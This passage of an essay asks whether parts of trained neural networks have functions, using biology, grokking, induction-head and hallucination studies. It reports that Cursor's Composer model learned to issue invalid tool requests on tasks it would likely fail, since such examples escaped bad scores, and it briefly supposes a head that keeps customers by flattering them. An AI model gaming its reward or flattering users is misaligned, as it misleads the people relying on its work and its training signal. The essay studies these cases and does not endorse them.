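For each linked pair of words, they used the strongest attention that any head gave. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. They trained three models with each treatment and got these averages, where the loss leaves out the added term and guessing would score 50% on grammar:

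| Treatment of the structure | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Lasting suppression clearly worsened both grammar and the loss. This effect may not have shown up in the 25 models because their heads differed too little. Suppressing the structure for only 3,000 steps did no harm and gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but this advantage was gone by 300,000.

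The model could do without the structure early in training but not later, which is closer to the opposite of a part that is useful early and dispensable later. To find a part that becomes dispensable, researchers would have to suppress it late in training, but Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suppressed the structure only early or throughout.

When the researchers suppressed the structure, the loss began to fall sharply at around 6,000 steps, apparently because the model was learning to use more distant words instead. Models did worst when the researchers lifted the suppression during this change. When they lifted it even later, the grammatical heads never made their sudden appearance. When two parts compete, the one that forms first can therefore prevent the other from forming.

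The selective neurons in image classifiers are a better candidate for a part that is useful early and dispensable later. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues cite a follow-up study which found that networks need the selectivity only briefly, near the start of training. If that is right, removing it from a finished classifier would do no harm, but preventing it from forming might. On Cummins's account, the selectivity has no function in the finished classifier. On the recent-history account, it is a vestige, and only the training history distinguishes it from something that was never useful.

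### Circuits that memorize

The clearest record of a part being displaced comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer model on addition in which sums wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got all of these right and nearly all the others wrong. After roughly 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

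The final model adds numbers by turning them into angles. Its score for a possible answer c to a + b is roughly a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 20 and c = 7, the quantity in brackets is 113, so every cosine is 1. If the five terms count equally, the right answer scores 5, whereas c = 8 scores about −2.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five values, they went back to earlier checkpoints, removed the corresponding terms from the model's output and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, this made little difference because the model was memorizing answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it did more and more damage because the adding circuit was growing, although the ordinary loss hardly changed on either the training pairs or the unseen pairs. Between 9,400 and 14,000, the weights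 shrank sharply and the model suddenly succeeded on the unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay was removing the memorizing circuit. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their models did not grok.

The memorizing circuit's function was to get the training pairs right. That task remained, but the adding circuit took it over and left less error to correct, so the gradient on the memorizing circuit became too weak to offset weight decay. With the settings Nanda and colleagues used, a weight that stopped receiving any gradient at pass 9,400 would have shrunk to 1% of its size by pass 14,000.

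The memorizing circuit also gave wrong answers to unseen pairs, but that cannot be why it disappeared, because those pairs never entered the loss. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* the circuit that generalizes, but not *for* generalizing. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that training selected for efficiency, meaning large logits from small weights. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every extra pair it stores, while the adding circuit needs the same weights however many pairs there are. Suppose that storing each pair takes 1 unit of weight and the adding circuit takes 1,000 in total. Then the adding circuit needs less weight only when there are more than 1,000 pairs.

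This led the researchers to predict a new effect. A model that had learned to add should go back to memorizing if they continued training it on few enough pairs. It did, and its accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero. The size of the drop didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. Because the researchers only removed examples, the adding circuit was still right about every example that remained, but memorization replaced it because memorizing so few pairs took smaller weights.

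The prediction is strong evidence for their explanation, though they acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. The case also bears on Saphra's argument, because nobody could have watched the adding circuit grow this way without first working out what the final model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive measures like these from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

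### An ability that fades

In grokking, a general solution replaces a narrow one. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the reverse. They trained models on sequences of eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a model could copy their label. But each character kept its label throughout training, so the model could store the labels in its weights instead.

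To tell the two apart, they tested the models on sequences with randomly assigned labels of 0 and 1, where only copying works. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell back, while the training loss kept decreasing. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy peaked, and stopping that early can make a temporary ability look permanent.

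A moderate penalty on large weights preserved copying for as long as Singh, Chan and colleagues trained their models. Such a penalty wears away parts that training does not maintain, but copying apparently requires smaller weights than storing thousands of labels, so the penalty weakened label storage more. Varma and colleagues suggest that their explanation of grokking also covers this case. Copying also faded more slowly in wider models, which fits the idea that the two solutions compete for room in the network.

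Singh, Chan and colleagues did not test large language models. They suspect that the many rare words in text have partly hidden the effect. In their experiments, the ability lasted longer when there were more classes, or when a few classes were common and most were rare.

### Old heads in a new strategy

The parts behind an ability can remain after the ability fades. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, repeated the experiment in a two-layer model with eight heads in each layer. Copying relied on the usual circuit of previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. After copying had faded, the induction heads remained, and the strategy that replaced copying relied mostly on them.

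In the new hybrid strategy, the model has stored which label goes with which character, but it gives that label only if the label also appears somewhere in the sequence, even beside the wrong image. The second-layer heads attend to the stored label and copy it to the output. The first-layer heads now attend to their own position instead of the previous token.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues confirmed this by combining layers from different checkpoints. They replaced the second layer in every earlier checkpoint with the one from the end of training, which made little difference to the model's behavior once the induction heads had formed. When they fixed the first layer at a given checkpoint and let the rest of the model change as it had in training, the model's behavior stopped changing. So the switch from one strategy to the other took place in the first layer.

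Whether the induction heads acquired a new function depends on how we describe the old one. They lost it and gained another if it was to label images from the examples in the sequence, but they kept it throughout if it was to copy the label they attend to. The second description describes their more immediate effect, and the experiment with the swapped layers supports it. The first-layer heads are a clearer case of new use because their immediate effect changed.

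### When a new use becomes a function

In another experiment, which resembles fine-tuning with some weights frozen, they first trained a model on sequences that only the hybrid strategy could solve. They then froze its second layer and trained the rest on sequences that only copying could solve. A model starting from random weights makes very slow progress on the copying sequences. The model learned to copy when the frozen layer came from between about 10 and 32 million sequences into the first round of training. Layers taken earlier or later did not help, and the researchers think the later ones had become too specialized.

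Training had put the frozen layer to a new use. On Cummins's account, this gives the layer a new function, but on the historical and feedback accounts it does not, because a frozen layer receives no feedback.

In ordinary fine-tuning the weights can change, so a new use can become a function. On the recent-history view, this happens when the new use explains why training has recently maintained the part. With weight decay, we can estimate how long that takes. Suppose that the new use of a weight replaces the old one completely and pulls on the weight just as hard. After s steps of fine-tuning, the share of the weight that comes from the new use is

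1 − e^(−s/τ)

where τ is again 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the decay rate. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay rate of 0.1, τ is 500,000 steps. After 1,000 steps, the new use accounts for 0.2% of the weight, and it takes about 347,000 steps to account for half.

There is no sharp moment at which a new use becomes a function, and after a short round of fine-tuning, pre-training still explains nearly everything about most parts. But if fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 because this raises the score for good answers, that effect immediately explains the extra 0.1, even though it explains almost nothing about the other 0.5.

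### Features across checkpoints

Following a feature through training is harder than following a head, because researchers must first match patterns in one checkpoint to patterns in the next. A crosscoder can do this by learning a single list of features for several checkpoints at once. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders on checkpoints of language models. They found that most features began to form around a particular point in training, and that more complex ones emerged later. They also traced causal connections between the features' development and the models' performance on tests. They interpret the pattern as two stages, in which a model first learns the statistics of text and then builds features.

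Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, asked whether a feature's history is evidence of its importance. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features that responded to the same tokens. About 50 features in each model were stable across at least four of the six checkpoints after the first. In the smaller model, removing them together raised the loss by 0.90 nats, while removing 49 shorter-lived features that held a similar position in the finished model raised it by 0.57. In the larger model, the increases were 0.52 and 0.14.

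The difference is convincing only in the larger model, since the margins of error overlap in the smaller one. Even in the larger model, the difference does not establish that lasting longer made the features important, because a strong feature may be easier for an autoencoder to find every time. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that matching features between separately trained autoencoders is error-prone, because autoencoders with different random starting points learn partly different features.

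About a third of the lasting features were already weakly active before training began. If the matching is right, a feature can start as an accident of the random weights, and training can then strengthen it because it is useful. On a historical account, the feature gains a function only when training starts to strengthen it, just as a chance mutation gains one only when selection starts to favor it.

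Stecher and colleagues also found that, for most of the lasting features, the set of tokens they responded to became stable early in training, but their directions, which determine how they affect the model's predictions, kept changing for much longer. Restoring the features' early directions did about as much damage as removing the features. Stecher and colleagues use "function" to mean the pattern of responses. In biological accounts, however, a function is an effect, so a feature's function could change during training even if it responded to the same tokens throughout.

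### Telling functions, side effects and vestiges apart

The prinia in Saphra's title is an African bird whose eggs have swirls and speckles that differ from one female to another. The better explanation for these markings is that they help a prinia tell its own eggs from those the cuckoo finch lays in its nest, though scientists once assumed they were camouflage. Some of the best evidence comes from birds that have spread to islands without such parasites, where their eggs gradually lose the markings over generations.

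On the islands, the markings disappeared after they stopped being beneficial. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues instead suppressed the structure itself in BERT and found that the model did worse on grammar. Their result is good evidence that BERT's performance on grammar depends on the heads, but not that the heads exist because they help with grammar. Testing that would require training BERT on text in which grammatical links don't help to predict the hidden word, and checking whether the heads still form. The HAPAX experiment did this kind of test for induction heads by excluding from the loss any tokens that copying could predict.

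Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether some effect of a head is its function. Four tests bear on the question, and each has different results if the effect is a function, if it is a side effect, or if the head is a vestige that training once kept for that effect:

| Test | Function | Side effect | Vestige |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the head from the finished model | Performance falls, unless other parts compensate | No change, unless the effect is useful by luck | No change, unless other parts have adapted to the head |
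| Remove it from each checkpoint | Performance falls at recent checkpoints | No change at any checkpoint, unless the effect is useful by luck | Performance falls at early checkpoints only |
| Suppress it during part or all of training | Lasting suppression does harm | No harm, unless the effect is useful by luck | Suppression may do harm early but not late |
| Take away the benefit and continue training | The head shrinks or changes more than in an untreated copy | Same as in an untreated copy | Same as in an untreated copy |

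Removing the head from the finished model does not show why the head is there. Removing it at earlier checkpoints too can show that it is a vestige, meaning that performance once depended on it but no longer does. But a head can also be useful at every checkpoint in ways that do not explain why it is there, such as helping with a kind of document that never appears in the training text. Only continuing training without the benefit can distinguish such a lucky effect from a function, so the most informative approach is to combine that test with removing the head at several checkpoints.

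Suppressing the head during training tests whether the model needs it to develop an ability. A researcher would use this method to discover a part that resembles the webbing that came before wings. The result can mislead if the suppression also disturbs something else, as Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues acknowledge about their own experiment.

Removing the benefit has drawbacks too. The examples that a researcher edits may reward several effects at once, so the head may shrink because of an effect the researcher hadn't considered. A rival may also be ready to do the job, as in grokking, so the untreated copy must have the same rivals. If decay acts over hundreds of thousands of steps, the head may hardly shrink in the time available. A quicker test is to weaken the head by, say, 20% in two copies of the model and continue training with the benefit in only one of them. If the head recovers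 only in that copy, the benefit can maintain it through training. This is direct evidence of current feedback, but not of what originally built the head.

No head in these studies has been through all four tests. Researchers have removed BERT's grammatical heads from finished models, watched them form and suppressed them, but have not taken away the benefit. For induction heads, they have taken away the benefit starting at the beginning of training, and the results are evidence about why the heads form but less about what maintains them later. Researchers often lack access to the training histories they need. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that it is rarer still to see more than one training run of a large model.

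## How learned components differ from organs

Training usually ends before anyone uses the model. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, notes that most language model providers train on fixed datasets and release a new model every few months. Between releases, the weights normally don't change. An animal's body, by contrast, keeps nourishing its heart for as long as the heart pumps.

### Frozen weights

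Suppose an anatomist keeps a zebra's heart in a jar, where it pumps nothing and receives no blood. On Cummins's account it has no function, because it can't pump. On the selected-effects theory it is still for pumping, because the pumping of earlier hearts explains why this zebra grew one. Mossio and colleagues hold that a trait loses its function when it no longer does what selection favored it for. They would not even call this heart dysfunctional, because they apply that term to a part that no longer contributes but that the organism still maintains.

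A frozen induction head is different because it still does its work whenever somebody uses the model. That work no longer affects the head's own weights, but they no longer have to be maintained against weight decay, which stopped when training did.

On the selected-effects theory, if training counts as selection at all, components keep their functions when training ends. On the recent-history account, whether they do depends on what counts as recent. If "recent" meant the last six months, every component would lose its function half a year after training, although the model had not changed. Griffiths's definition avoids this by measuring the recent past by how long a useless trait could last before we would expect it to shrink. A useless weight in a frozen model doesn't shrink, so the recent past includes the whole frozen period and the last stretch of training.

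Schwartz's proposal can give a different answer from the recent-history account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a trait that has stopped varying keeps its function as long as it is still adaptive. Suppose a company uses a frozen model only on documents where the right next word is usually the one that breaks a repetition. The induction head now makes the predictions worse, so on Schwartz's account continuing patterns is no longer its function. On the recent-history account it still is, because the last steps of training still explain the head's weights. The recent-history account is the better one for explaining why the head exists, but anyone deciding whether to remove it needs to know what it does now, which Cummins's account already covers.

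The feedback account faces a more serious problem. If a component has a function only while a feedback loop is running, every component loses its function when training ends and regains it when someone fine-tunes the model. That is hard to believe, since we don't think a heart loses its function when surgeons stop it during an operation. A defender could say that a part has a function if the loop would maintain it once training resumed, but that would also give functions to parts that are useful by luck and that no loop has ever maintained. It seems better to say that past feedback gives a part its function, and that the function lasts until something else changes the weights. This makes the feedback account historical too, though it doesn't require selection.

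Some models do keep learning while people use them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns users' responses into reward scores, adjusts all the weights and tests the result. It can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison on version 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

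This loop has also produced unwanted behavior. Cursor's model Composer sends requests to tools, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool requests, so an invalid request could never receive a bad score. Composer began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail.

The update rule for competing answers shows how this can happen. In this invented example, the model makes a real attempt at a hard task with probability 0.9, for an average score of −0.6, and makes an invalid request with probability 0.1, which counts as 0. The average score is −0.54, and the push on the invalid request is

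0.1 × (0 + 0.54) = 0.054

so training makes it more common. Cursor's solution was to count invalid requests as failures. If they score −1, the average falls to −0.64 and the push becomes

0.1 × (−1 + 0.64) = −0.036

so training makes them rarer.

Under the old rule, a component that produced invalid requests on hard tasks would have had the function of avoiding bad scores by doing so. Under the new rule, training worked against any such component. In a frozen model, the component would have stayed the same until the next release. Jackson and colleagues report only Composer's behavior, so it is unclear whether any single component was responsible.

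### Networks do not maintain themselves

On organizational accounts, including the one López-Díaz and Gershenson adopt, a part has a function only if it helps maintain the system that makes the part's own work possible. Composer's weights change because of their effects, but its attention heads do nothing to cool the chips or repair the disks it runs on. An induction head improves predictions, but better predictions do not by themselves keep a network in existence. On a strict reading of these accounts, the parts of a network therefore have no functions, either during training or after it.

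The network's need for outside help is not what disqualifies it, because Mossio and colleagues require a self-maintaining system to act on only some of the conditions it needs. A candle flame, for example, draws in oxygen but doesn't make its wax. In a footnote, they suggest that traits may differ from artifacts in that an organism both produces and maintains its traits, whereas an artifact, once made, does not depend on its makers to continue existing. This description of artifacts fits a hammer well but a language model in service less well, because the model runs only while somebody supplies power and replaces failed chips.

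One could reply that the system that maintains itself may be the model together with its company and customers, since developers keep useful models running and retire the rest. The induction head helps the model predict text, good predictions bring in money, and the money keeps the head running. This larger system also has many different parts, and it produced the head.

A company keeps or drops a whole model. Cursor's procedure, for example, has two loops. During training, each weight changes according to its own effect on the reward. The company then tests the new checkpoint as a whole and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse, so all its weights are kept or dropped together.

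Suppose a company requires a test score of 70, and a checkpoint scores 75. One head adds 0.5 to the score and another subtracts 0.2. The company releases the checkpoint, so both heads stay in use. Without the helpful head, the checkpoint would have scored 74.5 and the company would still have released it, so the head's contribution does not explain why it is still in use.

An organizational theorist could answer that bodies also maintain their parts whether or not they contribute. Blood feeds the cave fish's useless cyst as well as its heart, and the cyst lacks a function because it contributes nothing. In a network, likewise, the helpful head would have a function and the harmful one would not. This answer is fair, but it works best for parts that the model can't do without, such as its last layer. The heart's pumping explains why the heart is still there, since the fish would otherwise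 be dead. Mossio and colleagues extend functions to less vital parts, such as eyes. Blind people survive, but they have to find other ways of getting food and moving around, so the way a sighted person lives depends on the eyes. Removing one head from a large model rarely forces any such change on the company or its customers.

Natural selection also keeps or discards whole animals, but sexual reproduction puts each gene into many bodies with different combinations of other genes. Over the generations, a gene's own effect therefore influences how common it becomes. When a company tests a few checkpoints of one model, each attention head appears with nearly the same other heads every time.

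The reply also makes a head's function depend on how the company uses the model. If one server uses a model to answer customers and another archives the same file, the induction head has a function only on the first server. A theorist who thinks the heart in the jar has lost its function can accept this. But a head that keeps customers by flattering them would then have a function for the same reason as a head that predicts well, and in both cases the system that benefits would be the company.

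### Swampman and copied networks

The same network file can sit on two servers, whereas no two hearts are exactly alike, so philosophers have had to imagine exact copies of living things. In 1987 Donald Davidson described lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a change. Davidson nevertheless thought that the replica could not recognize Davidson's friends, because it had never met them, and that the sounds it made would mean nothing.

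Swampman's heart pumps, so it has a function in Cummins's sense. It has no selected-effects function, because no earlier heart's pumping explains why it exists. On the organizational account, it gains a function almost immediately, once the blood it pumps begins to feed its own muscle. Many people find it obvious that the heart of a man who walks and talks has a function, so they count the case as evidence against historical theories.

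Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, accepts that Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to somebody's interests. She writes that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking. Her argument is about what allows a science to generalize. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of genes from a shared stock and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. What is true of Davidson's body is also true of Swampman's, because they have the same inner structure. But no such history of copying and selection connects Swampman with other people, and he resembles them only because he resembles Davidson.

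David Papineau replies that the historical theory is like the claim that water is H₂O. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* explains that imagining another chemical that behaves just like water doesn't refute that claim. Fred Dretske imagined a whirlwind that assembles an exact double of his Toyota. He expected people to agree that the double's fuel gauge does not have the function of showing how much fuel is in the tank.

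Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that dismissing Swampman as fictitious does not save historical theories of what thoughts are about. Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, agrees with Millikan that Swampman fails as a counterexample, but uses him to ask which scientific explanations would still succeed if a creature had no history. Similarly, we can learn whether a can opener's color matters by removing the color, even just in imagination, and asking whether it would still open cans.

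Neural networks provide several versions of the Swampman case, some of them real. The most ordinary is a file copy. Engineers can put a trained model on a thousand servers, and none of these copies has been through training. But each copy has its weights because the original had them, and the original had them because of their effects on the loss. Swampman lacks this causal link. Millikan's definition of function relies on copying, so on her account a copied attention head has the original's function.

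Engineers spread large training runs over many chips and restart them from saved files when machines fail, so the head at step 5,001 may already be a copy of the head at step 5,000. This makes it awkward to deny that a copied head has a function on the grounds that the feedback never ran through that particular head. Copying also preserves vestiges and side effects, but it doesn't turn them into functions.

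The closest counterpart to Swampman is a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained network. If each weight takes 16 bits and every pattern of bits is equally likely, the chance of matching a model with 3 million weights is one in 2^48,000,000, so this will never happen. Smaller coincidences seem to be common, though, since Stecher and colleagues found that some lasting features were already weakly active before training. A historical theorist therefore can't dismiss accidental usefulness in networks as purely hypothetical.

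A part that is useful by accident can acquire a function later. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests that Swampman's thoughts might begin without meaning and gain it as his brain adjusts them to the world. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Nicholas Shea also accepts that a newly made Swampman's states would not immediately have settled content. A weight under decay acquires its function gradually. If training keeps an accidentally useful weight at the same size, and updates fade with a time constant of 25,000 steps, training accounts for half of the weight after about 17,300 steps.

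By Richmond's method, explaining why a network's weights have their values requires its history. Explaining how the network arrives at "Mary" does not, because any ablation would have the same effect on the chance match as on its trained twin. Predictions about further training don't depend on the history either, because if both networks receive the same data and the same settings, including the running averages that the training procedure keeps, their weights will change in exactly the same way. For an engineer who wonders whether head 10.7 will survive fine-tuning, the head's history is good evidence, but the outcome depends on the present weights and the new training.

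People can also write a network's weights without training it. The program Tracr turns instructions in a small programming language into the weights of a transformer network. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) used Tracr on two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One program looks for the pair with a single rule, while the other checks the previous letter and the current letter separately and combines the results. The two networks' outputs agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of one to four letters made from "a" and "b". Only one of the networks had a part written into it for checking the previous letter, so networks with the same outputs can have parts with different functions.

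Language models can now write weights too. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes models that appear to work out a strategy for a game, describe the features it needs and then set the weights. Some of the weights are as large as 1,000, which makes the units behave like on/off switches. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), language models that could choose their own design stored facts in a table, one per row. A model could describe what each weight meant, and find and correct a wrong one.

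Since training didn't shape these parts, they didn't get functions through feedback from the loss. But they fit Wright's formula, as windshield wipers do, because each is there for what it does. When a language model writes the weights, Millikan's derived functions can cover the case if training gave the model the function of producing what people ask for. The weights would then get their function from the model's, as a chameleon's new shade of green gets its function from that of the mechanism that produces it. We wouldn't have to decide whether the model has purposes of its own.

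The accounts give these verdicts:

| Network | Present contribution | Historical account | Feedback through the loss | Organizational account, read strictly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File copy | Same functions as the original | Same functions as the original | Same functions, if feedback on the original counts | None |
| Chance match | Same functions as its trained twin | None at first | None until training maintains a part | None |
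| Written weights | Whatever the parts contribute | Functions from the writer, unless the account requires selection of the part itself | None until training maintains a part | None |

A single network can combine these origins. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes how to insert exact digital circuits into a trained language model without further training, so that written circuits work beside learned heads. *Spec2Weights* (2026) cites a 1994 method that put rules into a network's starting weights and then trained the network. A part made this way starts with the function its author gave it, but training can later preserve the part because of a different effect.

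### Damage, unfamiliar inputs and errors

If someone writes a weight incorrectly, the mistake is the writer's. It is harder to say how a learned weight could go wrong, because the weights in an intact file don't change over time the way a heart weakens with age.

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) argue that a copy of a program cannot malfunction. On their definition, a thing dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than we can justifiably expect from things of its type. A starter motor with missing teeth dysfunctions because normal starters of that type fail less often. But all copies of a program behave alike, so no copy can be worse than the others. If a scratched disc corrupts an instruction, the fault is in the hardware. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them, every copy adds correctly and the error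 is in the design.

They treat harmful side effects separately and call them misfunctions, as when a camera takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the user. They think a type of software can misfunction only in a loose sense, by comparison with similar software that lacks the side effect.

In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) reply that this argument assumes that software is self-contained and that engineers use it to control a machine completely. They reject both assumptions, arguing that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and that creating and running it involves many people. Its performance can therefore vary in undesirable ways without a hardware failure or a design error.

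The argument that every fault is a design error is even weaker for trained networks, because nobody designed the induction head. But if all copies of a head do the same thing, comparing them still can't reveal that the head is failing. The historical account provides another standard, the effect that training kept the head for.

Damage is the clearest case of failing by that standard. In some common number formats, changing a single bit in a computer's memory can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. A head that training kept for copying the right token would probably stop doing so if it contained that weight. The head that copies the wrong token after an engineer rounds off its weights also fails to do what training kept it for. Floridi and colleagues could blame the memory chip or the engineer, perhaps rightly, but the head has still failed at its function.

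A component's failure on unfamiliar inputs need not be a malfunction. Floridi and colleagues point out that if a missile is built for slow aircraft, its inability to hit a modern jet is irrelevant to whether it is working properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise allows that a function may be to do something in a particular situation. If all the training texts were shorter than 8,000 tokens, an induction head that loses track of repeats in a text of a million tokens is not malfunctioning, even if the model serves its user badly.

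The hardest case is an undamaged part that contributes to an error on an ordinary input. Language models sometimes invent facts, and in 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested the model with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When asked to complete a sentence about which sport he plays, the model guessed pickleball. When a user asked the same question in a conversation, it apologized and said it had no record of him.

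Their measurements suggest that conversations activate a group of "can't answer" features by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model then answers "basketball". To test this, the researchers increased the activity of the known-entity and related "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they reduced the known-answer features' activity during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty.

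The mechanism is probably only part of the explanation, because some results did not fit it. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The changes to the features also had to be large compared with their normal activity.

They then looked at an error the model made without any interference. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the known-entity and known-answer features. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

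*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already reported similar features in a base model, which had not yet been fine-tuned for conversation. The same features affected whether the chat version declined to answer, which suggests that fine-tuning put an existing mechanism to a new use. The researchers also found that the features disrupt the attention of later heads that normally carry facts about a person to the end of the question.

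Whether the known-entity features malfunctioned on Karpathy's name depends on what they are for. If they are for marking familiar names, they worked correctly. If they are for letting the model answer only when it has learned the answer, they failed, because the model recognized the name but hadn't learned about the papers. In training, familiar names and learned answers probably occurred together most of the time, like flies and small dark moving things in the frog's surroundings. The training history may therefore fit both descriptions equally well.

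Even if the features' function is to let the model answer when it has learned the answer, they can fail without malfunctioning. Suppose fine-tuning includes 1,000 questions about familiar names, and the model has learned the answers to 950. Compared with declining, a right answer gains 1 point and an invented one loses 10. Suppressing refusals gains 950 points and loses 500, so training strengthens the suppression. The 50 invented answers are then a side effect of a mechanism that is useful overall. Before fine-tuning, guessing a plausible sport for Batkin lowered the loss, so an equally false answer would not have been a failure of function.

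The difference between malfunction and error affects how engineers can fix the problem. If rounding has damaged the mechanism, more training on the old data should tend to repair it, because lowering the loss moves the weights back. If the invented answers are a side effect of a useful mechanism, more training on the same data will leave most of them in place, so the engineers would have to change the data or the scores. For example, if each invented answer lost 20 points, suppressing the refusals would lose 1,000 points and gain only 950, and training would weaken the suppression.

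A model's wrong output can often be called an error without claiming that any part has malfunctioned. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) treats an invented answer as a misclassification, in which the system accepts a weakly supported guess as an answer. One of its remedies is an external check, which could catch such answers whether or not any part of the model was broken. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, also count malfunction as only one of several ways a computation can go wrong.

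Calling an error a malfunction adds information when the component does worse than it did on the same inputs while training was maintaining it. Researchers can check this by comparing the component with a saved checkpoint. The invented paper is an error, but nobody has shown that the known-entity features once handled Karpathy's name better, so there is no evidence yet that it is a malfunction.
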